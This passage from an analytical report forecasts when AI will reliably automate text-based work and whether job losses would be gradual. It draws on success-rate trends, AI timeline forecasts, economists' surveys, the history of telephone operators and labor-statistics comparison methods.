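years to wait = (log-odds at the threshold − log-odds now) ÷ yearly gain

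### Dates for a 90-minute task

Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates for 2030 but don't give dates for particular thresholds. The dates below are calculated from their July coefficients, starting with a 90-minute task at 71% in the third quarter of 2025 and adding 0.411 a year. Each date is when a leading model with that success rate would be released, which may be well before most firms use it. The last column applies the product rule to a job of ten such tasks, assuming that errors are independent and nobody fixes them.

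| Success rate | Date for a 90-minute task | Success rate of the ten-step job at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | October 2026 | 11% |
| 90% | September 2028 | 35% |
| 95% | July 2030 | 60% |
| 98% | November 2032 | 82% |
| 99% | July 2034 | 90% |
| 99.5% | April 2036 | 95% |

The choice of threshold can move the date by almost eight years, from 2026 for 80% success to 2034 for 99%. Once AI succeeds most of the time, cutting its failure rate by a factor of ten takes five and a half to six years. Task length matters much less, since AI reaches each success rate on a 24-hour task about 11 months later than on a 90-minute one.

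For the two-hour, $80 task in the earlier cost example, using AI with a check saved money even before the survey's trend began. If an undetected error costs $400, the firm should stop checking once AI succeeds about 94% of the time, which would happen in early 2030 on the survey's trend. The date moves to spring 2036 if an error costs $4,000 and to the end of 2041 if it costs $40,000. Cheaper checking also delays the date. If the check took 15 minutes instead of 30, dropping it would save only $10 a task, and with $400 errors the firm should keep checking until late 2031.

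The ten-step job improves fastest between September 2028 and July 2030, when each step's success rate rises 5 percentage points and the whole job's rises 25. The job reaches 90% in June 2034, or in autumn 2032 if a person catches half of the errors at every step. If all ten steps always failed together, it would reach 90% in September 2028, when each step does. So a forecaster who knew exactly how AI would improve at each task could still misdate the job by almost six years if they didn't know how its errors overlap.

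### Legal work and repair work

The survey's average success rates give a rough order in which job families would reach 90%. If all families improve at the common pace, written tasks in installation and repair, which had the highest success rate, would reach 90% in autumn 2027, and legal work, which had the lowest, would do so in autumn 2029.

That two-year lag is uncertain. The two families are further apart in the April data, and at April's pace of improvement the lag is almost three years. Comparing the highest and lowest of 22 families also tends to exaggerate the difference, because chance errors help put a family at either end. The averages also combine weak and strong models, and the families' tasks differ in length.

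Differences in thresholds can easily matter more than the lag. If a law firm needed a 99% success rate and a repair shop needed 90%, the repair shop would automate nearly eight years earlier. If the law firm needed only 80%, because a lawyer would read everything anyway, both would reach their thresholds in the same month.

### How far the dates move

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The two rows with a different yearly gain keep the same starting point in 2025.

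| Assumption | 90% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July trend | September 2028 | November 2032 | July 2034 |
| April coefficients | March 2029 | November 2033 | September 2035 |
| Yearly gain doubles | March 2027 | March 2029 | February 2030 |
| Yearly gain halves | November 2031 | February 2040 | July 2043 |
| Complementary log-log curve | February 2029 | January 2034 | February 2036 |
| Success rate can't pass 95% | July 2029 | never | never |

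Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty. The standard error of the yearly gain is 0.020, which puts the date of reaching 98% success between March 2032 and August 2033, with 95% confidence. If the gain could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, that date would span 11 years. The April and July versions give dates that differ by six months for 90% success and by over a year for 99%.

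The last two rows change the shape of the curve. The complementary log-log curve is also S-shaped but approaches 100% more slowly than the logistic. Mertens and colleagues tried it and found their forecasts held up. If this curve is drawn through the logistic trend's values for mid-2024 and mid-2025, the 90% date comes only four months later, but the 99% date comes a year and a half later.

The two curves separate at the top because there is little data there to choose between them. In the April version, the fitted success rates of most observed tasks lay between 40% and 70%, and Mertens and colleagues warn that other curves could give materially different dates near the ends. Small errors in the success rate also shift the forecast date more near the top, because progress is slower there. At 70%, AI gains a percentage point in about six weeks, but going from 98% to 99% takes 20 months.

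The row with a 95% ceiling is plausible because some graders will reject good work that they misread or would have done differently. If they reject one sound answer in 20, the measured success rate can't pass 95% however good AI becomes. The survey graded only AI answers, so nobody knows how much competent human work would have scored 7 or more. Mixing some of that work, unlabeled, with the AI answers would show where the ceiling is and probably improve the long-range forecasts more than another 60,000 grades of AI answers.

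### Whether the trend is an upper bound

Mertens and colleagues give three reasons for treating their forecast as an upper bound. The computing power behind leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude, and sustaining that growth may cost too much. Progress in algorithms may be slowing, and computer hardware is approaching physical limits.

By contrast, the 2026 evidence suggests faster progress. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The survey's trend covers almost the same period, so METR's multiplier can be applied directly to the trend's 0.411. If the multiplier held for the surveyed tasks, AI would reach 98% success on a 90-minute task between early 2028 and early 2031, earlier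 than the trend's date of November 2032.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over in full. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument. The estimate also draws on models that Anthropic had not released, which a hotel or a law firm could not buy to automate its work. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could instead fit one jump and otherwise steady progress.

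Progress also varies with the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that developers have made their fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer during training. Most of the surveyed tasks have no such check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

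AI is improving even there. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." Two verbal ratings are hard to turn into a yearly gain, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

The July trend looks more like a middle case than an upper bound. Progress may still slow in the 2030s, which would matter most for the 98% and 99% dates, but it didn't slow in the first year after the survey's newest models came out. A forecaster who treats the trend as the fastest plausible case would leave out the outcome that gives workers the least time.

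### Whether growth is exponential at all

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) raise another challenge in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

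They also offer a reason to expect this shape. In their second model, an AI system's ability is the product of two technologies: the underlying language model, and the training that teaches it to reason through a problem before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. The first passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the estimate for the second was June 2026. Because the two are multiplied, a new technology can keep the total growing quickly while an older one levels off. A long exponential may therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and growth stops if no new one arrives.

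Ge and colleagues' first curve fits the 15 points much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But that is partly because they chose their curve to minimize this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

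Later models are evidence against the simple S-curve. That curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's horizons were around two hours in mid-2025, so an inflection point then would put the ceiling at about four hours. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend, which they estimated doubles horizons about every four months. At that pace, horizons would have passed four hours before the end of 2025. By May, METR was warning readers about estimates above 16 hours.

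The two-part model has been tested less, because its projections and METR's stay close until July 2026. METR's November finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially is evidence against a plateau this year. It doesn't refute the more general point that a short run of data can fit very different futures. The same objection applies to the survey's trend.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

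Forecasts that seem to disagree about dates are often about different events. The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and by the end of that year reaches superintelligence, which means it is far better than people at every kind of thinking.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's review of its own forecasts, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July update raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's 2027 events would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029.

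The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

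Neither event requires a company to lay anyone off. A company that values its AI more than its engineers may keep both, just as an accounting firm that would rather lose a clerk than its spreadsheets still employs clerks. The forecasters who gave mid-2028 as the date for an Automated Coder did not predict that programmers would be out of work that year.

In the April revision, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. If horizons double every four months, that brings the forecast date forward by about six months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about five months at the same doubling rate. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in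 every version of the analysis.

The estimated doubling time still depends on which tasks are used. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task set, which was one reason for the April revision. The bigger problem is deciding how long a horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

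In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues against applying these horizons to real work. He compared them with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for AI performance on their own tasks. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed the benchmark at a doubling every four months, it would be about 20 months behind. That would delay a forecast but not overturn it. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks that staff handed over may have changed. If the gap is still widening after another year, forecasts that take dates for real work straight from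 the benchmark trend will be hard to defend.

### Forecasts about jobs and the economy

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. By May 2030, the end of that window, leading models would succeed on about 95% of 90-minute tasks if the survey's trend continued. That is high enough for the $80 task to go unchecked when an error costs $400, but not when it costs $4,000. A ten-step job with independent errors would come out right less than 60% of the time. For Amodei to be right, AI would have to improve faster than the trend, or firms would have to cut junior staff and have the remaining workers check the output. The second is possible, since one experienced lawyer with AI may be able to do what used to take a lawyer and two juniors.

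Economists expect much less disruption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents judged which of several scenarios would be closest to the state of AI in 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and manages complex business roles. In the "rapid" one, it outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people.

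On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected unemployment of about 6%. They expected labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, or some 10 million jobs by 2050.

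The economists' forecast for a world with AI far beyond today's is milder than Amodei's forecast for the next few years. Their written reasons include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity and computers. But some of their caution may come from working with data that include nothing like the rapid scenario. Their 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 under that scenario was wide, from 45.5% to 61%.

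Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Better estimates of when AI will gain particular abilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Two people could agree that AI will reach 95% on the surveyed tasks in 2030 and still expect unemployment rates 10 points apart.

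### The record of the 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine O\*NET measures, such as originality, finger dexterity and social perceptiveness, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted any occupation above 70% as high risk.

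Frey and Osborne had said they were estimating only how many jobs could be automated, not how many would be. Many readers still took their estimate as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. US payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025, so that prediction has failed badly so far, although the two decades don't end until 2033.

Part of the problem was rating whole occupations. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise using what individual workers said they did, and the share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do something hard to automate.

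The ranking of occupations by risk has held up better than the 47% figure. A 2021 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a related measure of risk to compare occupations in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Other causes could explain some of this difference, and the ranking was still wrong about some occupations. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automatable and bookkeeping clerks 98%, yet official projections now show employment growing for accountants and auditors and shrinking for bookkeeping clerks.

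### An order, a range or a date

A date for a named occupation is reliable only if all of these assumptions are right. Suppose a forecaster is estimating when AI could do a paralegal's whole job correctly 90% of the time. If they start from the average success rate for legal work, double the yearly gain and assume that errors always coincide, the date is autumn 2027. If they instead halve the yearly gain and assume that the job has ten steps that fail independently, the date is 2045. Neither date includes the time firms take to adopt AI, or the parts of the job that involve clients and courts.

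The order in which tasks reach their thresholds is more reliable than the dates, because it doesn't depend on the yearly gain if all the tasks improve at the same rate. Suppose AI succeeds at drafting internal summaries 60% of the time and firms need 90%, while it succeeds at checking court filings 80% of the time and firms need 99%. On the July trend, the summaries reach their threshold in 4.4 years and the filings in 7.8. If the gain doubles, the waits are 2.2 and 3.9 years, and if it halves, they are 8.7 and 15.6 years. The summaries come first in all three cases, even though AI is worse at them today. A firm can work out this order by measuring its own success rates and error costs, without predicting the future of AI research.

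AI can reach a high success rate sooner on work it currently does worse, if it improves much faster at that work. Its success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects is about half its predicted rate on 90-minute text tasks. But if the rate on the projects kept rising at the past year's pace in log-odds, it would reach 90% in autumn 2027, a year before the rate on the text tasks. A forecaster should therefore compare tasks of a similar kind, and measure AI's success on each kind at least twice to learn how fast it is improving.

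The most useful forecast for paralegals would list tasks in the order AI is likely to take them over, with a range of years for each. It should include the threshold and yearly gain used to calculate each range, so that a law school or a ministry can recalculate the ranges when new grades come in.

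## Whether gradual progress leads to gradual job loss

Knowing when AI will be able to do a paralegal's tasks doesn't settle when paralegals will lose work. The hope that a rising tide gives people time to prepare rests on five premises:

1. AI's success rate on each kind of work rises gradually.
2. Firms' use of AI rises along with its success rate.
3. Employment falls gradually as use rises.
4. Labor statistics show the fall early enough to be useful.
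5. Workers and governments act on what they see.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true. The first is uncertain for single tasks, because average performance can rise smoothly even if AI goes from failure to success suddenly on each task, at different times.

Mertens and colleagues make only part of the argument. They say that broad, fairly predictable improvement gives workers, firms and governments a "limited but potentially valuable window of several years" to adapt. They also call the rising tide a double-edged sword, because it leaves people fewer kinds of text work to move into. They stress that they measured what AI can do, not what firms use it for, and they leave the effects on employment to later research. Their survey therefore provides no direct evidence for the second and third premises.

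### How far use has followed ability

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

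Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But Gallup's broader figure could include people who have a chatbot reword an email twice a year, and such light use doesn't take work away from anyone.

Adoption of AI is far behind its abilities. The survey's trend implies that today's leading models give usable answers to about 81% of 90-minute text tasks, yet only about one employee in six uses AI every day. In the interview with Lorica, Thompson also says that adoption lags behind what AI can do.

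Part of the delay occurs because firms have to change how they work. In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), the transcript of a June event, Thompson describes research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on manufacturers that adopted AI. Their productivity fell at first and their inventories rose, because adopting AI disrupted systems that were already highly optimized. Productivity later recovered, forming a J-shaped curve. Thompson's group sees a similar dip in profit margins at S&P 500 companies outside the technology sector. Software teams face a similar problem, since programmers write code faster with AI but their colleagues may find that code harder to review.

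This dip probably slows job loss, but it could also hide it. While a firm runs its old and new systems side by side, it needs all its staff and perhaps a few more. It saves labor only once the reorganization works. For several years, an observer might see AI use rising and employment holding steady, and conclude that AI doesn't eliminate jobs, shortly before the cuts begin. It is also unclear how well the manufacturing result applies to offices, which can try a chatbot and drop it a day later.

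Delayed adoption can also be sudden. Suppose AI becomes good enough to take over another 5% of a firm's work each year. If the firm always adopts four years late, its use of AI still rises by 5 percentage points a year. If it waits four years and then reorganizes once, 20% of the work moves to AI at once. High fixed costs make the second pattern more likely, because the firm will want to reorganize less often. Workers get more time in both cases, but they can see the change happening only in the first.

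### Shrinking without layoffs

A firm that needs fewer people can often avoid layoffs through attrition, which means not replacing those who leave. For example, if ten of an insurer's 100 claims clerks leave each year, it could cut ten of those jobs in a year without laying anyone off.

| Fall in clerks needed, first year | New hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
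| 15 | 0 | 5 |

If the insurer needs 5% fewer clerks, it relies on attrition and hires half as many new ones. Current clerks see the department shrink slowly, but a graduate looking for a first job finds half as many openings within the first year.

Employers can cut more jobs through attrition when turnover is high. A call center that loses 40% of its staff every year could shrink very fast without dismissing anyone, but a government office where people stay for 20 years would have to dismiss people to shrink that fast.

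### Why many firms might cut at once

National employment can fall smoothly even if every firm reorganizes in a single step, as long as firms do so at different times over many years. Shared suppliers and competition could cause many firms to reorganize at about the same time. Competing insurers often buy software from the same supplier, and if that supplier adds an AI agent to its claims system, all its customers could get it in the same week. And once one insurer processes claims more cheaply and lowers its prices, its competitors come under pressure to copy it before their next planned reorganization.

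These mechanisms are plausible, but McKinsey's flat 37% is some evidence against a rush so far. A new model reaches every business at about the same time, yet most have not reported any effect on profit. Simultaneous release seems to matter less while each firm has to do its own last-mile work, and it would matter more if suppliers started doing that work for their customers.

### Job loss in recessions

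More evidence suggests that job cuts cluster in recessions. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied US employment in routine occupations, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, which follow set procedures. In *The Trend is the Cycle* (2012), they found that roughly nine-tenths of the job loss in these occupations since the mid-1980s happened within about a year of a recession. The jobs didn't come back, which they argue is why total employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09.

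A firm has good reasons to wait for a slump before redesigning its work around a new technology. The redesign takes staff away from their usual work, which loses sales if orders are plentiful. In a slump it disrupts less, and the firm badly needs the savings. A technology that improves steadily for a decade could therefore cause most of its job losses in two bad years.

Other economists doubt that technology explains the pattern. In *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan found that middle-skill jobs have always risen and fallen with the economy more than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ many of these workers. They also found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at the same time, including the high-skill workers whom the long-run trend favors.

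The pattern may also be limited to the United States. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment did not. Industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, recovered their jobs no more slowly than before. According to a summary by IZA, a labor economics institute, they suggest that the US may differ in how its firms adopt technology or in its policies and institutions, such as extended unemployment benefits and weaker unions.

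US data do show a change at about the right time. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, a study of occupations from 1976 to 2013, found that both routine and non-routine employment began to move differently with the economy around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly from the next three recessions.

Much of this dispute is about why recoveries are slow, but how much warning people get depends on when the jobs disappear. A bookkeeper laid off in a recession loses the job suddenly, whatever the ultimate cause. Foote and Ryan's point about volatile industries matters more for AI. If routine jobs were cut at the same time because so many were in industries like construction, insurance clerks and paralegals might be less exposed to the same pattern.

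However, a study of job advertisements suggests that offices also restructure in recessions. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared US metropolitan areas before and after the 2008 recession in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). In hard-hit areas, the share of advertisements asking for education or experience rose by about 5 percentage points more than in lightly hit ones. The gap lasted until at least the end of 2015 and was largest for routine office work. The areas and firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment.

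Employers may raise their requirements when they have plenty of applicants. *Downskilling* (Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance, 2016) found that employers relaxed their requirements as unemployment fell between 2010 and 2014. The supply of applicants probably explains some of the increase in requirements, but not why firms that raised them also bought more equipment. Hershbein and Kahn's interpretation, that the recession sped up a change already under way, fits both facts better.

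A recession in the next few years looks like the most likely way for gradual AI progress to lead to sudden job loss in the United States. Firms would already have AI tools that many of them had put off using, and the recession would give them a reason to start.

### Telephone operators

Mechanical switches replaced telephone operators slowly across the country but suddenly in each city. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920, about 2% of all working women in the United States did this job, and about 4% of the young, white, American-born women whom AT&T preferred to hire. Mechanical switches then let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in each city.

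Automatic telephone switching dates from around 1890, but AT&T began installing it only in the late 1910s. By 1930, 32% of the telephones in its network had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. AT&T converted the last ones in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to automate the single task of connecting calls. A 2022 draft, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, traces the delay partly to the operators' links with nearly every other part of the business.

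In a smaller city, by contrast, the switch itself usually happened all at once, in a few minutes, after two or three years of getting regulators' approval, preparing equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939.

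Most of this was not visible in national totals. The table uses census counts of telephone-industry operators from Feigenbaum and Gross. "Young women" refers to white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Young women | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Everyone else | 21,000 | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |

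The number of telephone operators was still rising in 1930, when almost a third of the network's telephones had dials, because the network was growing so fast. Over the next decade the number of operators fell by only 16%, but the number of young women in the job fell by 61%. The Depression and longer schooling probably account for some of the drop among young women. The operators who remained handled long-distance and emergency calls, which took more experience.

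AT&T could have avoided most layoffs through attrition, since up to 40% of its operators left each year. At that rate, if it had stopped filling permanent posts when it began preparing a city for the machines, it would have lost 64% of its operators there after two years and 78% after three, close to the reduction the machines made possible. But this assumes all operators were equally likely to leave. Many young women stayed only briefly, and older women were more likely to have made a career of the job.

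### What happened to the operators and to those who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, because many had married and changed their names. They compared operators whose city had switched with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with similar working women in the same neighborhoods.

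Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. For those who had been over 25, the difference was 12 to 14 points, compared with 5 points for those aged 16 to 20. The older group was also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

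A census taken every ten years doesn't show what happened to workers in between. A 1933 government report followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterward.

The telephone operators probably had some warning. Preparation took years, and local newspapers covered the change because residents needed to know when to start dialing. Long-serving operators still did badly when the sudden change came. Advance notice helps less when someone has spent ten years learning a job that is about to disappear.

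Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of them with jobs was almost exactly what Feigenbaum and Gross would have expected without the switch. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

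This result is less certain than it sounds. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The margin of error on the employment rate is about 0.8 points either way, so a fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs is just inside the 95% range. The wage data are even weaker and can't rule out a 10% change in pay. In cities where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switch. New jobs appeared when the local economy was healthy enough to create them, which is another reason to worry about automation during a recession.

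### For whom the change would be gradual

AI is more likely to reduce employment gradually across the country than at any one employer. Total employment depends on thousands of separate decisions, and as long as firms make them at different times, it will change slowly even if each firm acts in one step. That is some comfort to a ministry that budgets for unemployment benefits, at least outside recessions, but not to a claims clerk whose job depends on one insurer's decision. The clerk will see gradual change mainly if the insurer adopts AI bit by bit and enough colleagues leave on their own.

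People looking for their first job may be the first to lose out, because openings can disappear before anyone is laid off, but they have also invested the least in a particular occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most automation today to come more slowly than it did for telephone operators, which would give future workers more time to choose their training.

Young women who would once have become telephone operators could become typists because the new automatic switches didn't affect typing. The switches took over one task in one industry while demand for other office work was growing. If AI is improving at most text-based work at a similar pace, many of the jobs that displaced office workers would move into are under pressure at the same time. Even in the operators' case, more of the next generation went into restaurant work, usually at lower pay, than into office work.

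A rising tide therefore gives new workers more time than the operators had, but probably worse alternatives. In 1925, a school could have prepared future operators for office work by teaching them to type. A school that trains claims clerks today would have to prepare them instead for work that combines text with physical or personal tasks, which usually takes longer to learn.

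## Whether the statistics would show the change in time

A slow loss of jobs gives workers and governments warning only if someone can see it happening, which can mean three things. Forecasters can predict that AI will become able to do a kind of work, statisticians can notice that fewer people are employed to do it, and economists can show that AI caused the fall.

MIT FutureTech's survey helps predict only what AI will be able to do, which may be enough for a student choosing a career. An unemployment office has to notice that people are losing work, but it can pay them without knowing why. For example, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next. If high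 interest rates have stopped insurers from hiring claims clerks, the jobs may come back when rates fall. If AI has taken over the work, they probably won't.

### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

Employment in an occupation rises and falls for many reasons, so a fall alone is weak evidence that AI caused it. Economists usually compare occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after AI arrived. Suppose each group has 100,000 workers in 2022. By 2026, the more exposed group has shrunk by 7% and the less exposed group has grown by 3%. If both would have grown by 3% without AI, AI has reduced the more exposed group's growth by 10 percentage points, or 10,000 jobs.

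This conclusion assumes that AI had no effect on the less exposed group. Throughout the table, AI lowers the more exposed group's figure by 10 points, and only its effect on the less exposed group varies.

| Effect on the less exposed group | More exposed | Less exposed | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7% | +3% | 10 points |
| AI cuts its employment by 6 points | −7% | −3% | 4 points |
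| AI cuts its employment by 10 points | −7% | −7% | 0 points |
| It takes in half of the displaced workers | −7% | +8% | 15 points |

In the third row, AI has eliminated 20,000 jobs and the method detects no effect. A rising tide makes this error more likely, because AI improves at most text-based work at a similar pace. In a discussion published by the think tank American Compass, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes AI as "diffusing in every direction at once." The comparison still works while firms adopt AI faster in some occupations than in others, but it will miss more of the effect as the slower occupations catch up.

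The last row shows the opposite error, a gap that is too large. Clerks who lose office work may take jobs in shops or warehouses, which raises employment in the comparison group. If AI is also reducing other office work, more of these clerks will have to take those jobs.

The comparison group can change even if AI does none of its work. Hampole and colleagues estimate that occupations such as food preparation shrank as a share of total employment between 2010 and 2023. The firms employing these workers rarely used AI and grew more slowly than firms that used it.

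### Better comparison groups

Physical occupations are an alternative comparison group because language models can't do manual work, but they differ from office jobs in other ways. Construction depends heavily on interest rates, and few physical jobs require a degree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that graduates made up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing office work with physical work therefore largely means comparing graduates with non-graduates.

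Another option is to compare the same occupation at firms that use AI and firms that don't, as Hampole and colleagues did. But adopters tend to differ from other firms, and an adopter may take customers from a rival, which then cuts staff. The comparison would treat those cuts as if they had happened without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI, and that data on AI adoption by firms are poor.

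In the states that use Anthropic's Claude most relative to their labor force, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% after November 2022. The fall was smallest in the states that use Claude least. This pattern is some evidence of an effect of AI, but the states that use Claude most are probably also where technology firms hired most during the pandemic and so had the most hiring to reverse.

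Different adoption dates would be better still. AT&T replaced its telephone operators at different times in different cities, so economists could compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't. A new AI model, however, reaches every city on the same day. Firms reorganize their work around AI at different times, but they rarely publish the dates.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

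The strongest evidence of an effect so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll company ADP's records for a fixed set of firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

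The team also separated occupations in which people mostly have Claude do the work from those in which they mostly use it for help. An increase of one standard deviation in the first kind of use went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in young workers' employment, but the second kind had no clear relationship with it. This pattern favors AI as an explanation, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously vary with how people use Claude.

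The next table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The team adjusted for other features of the occupations and used the firms it could follow from 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
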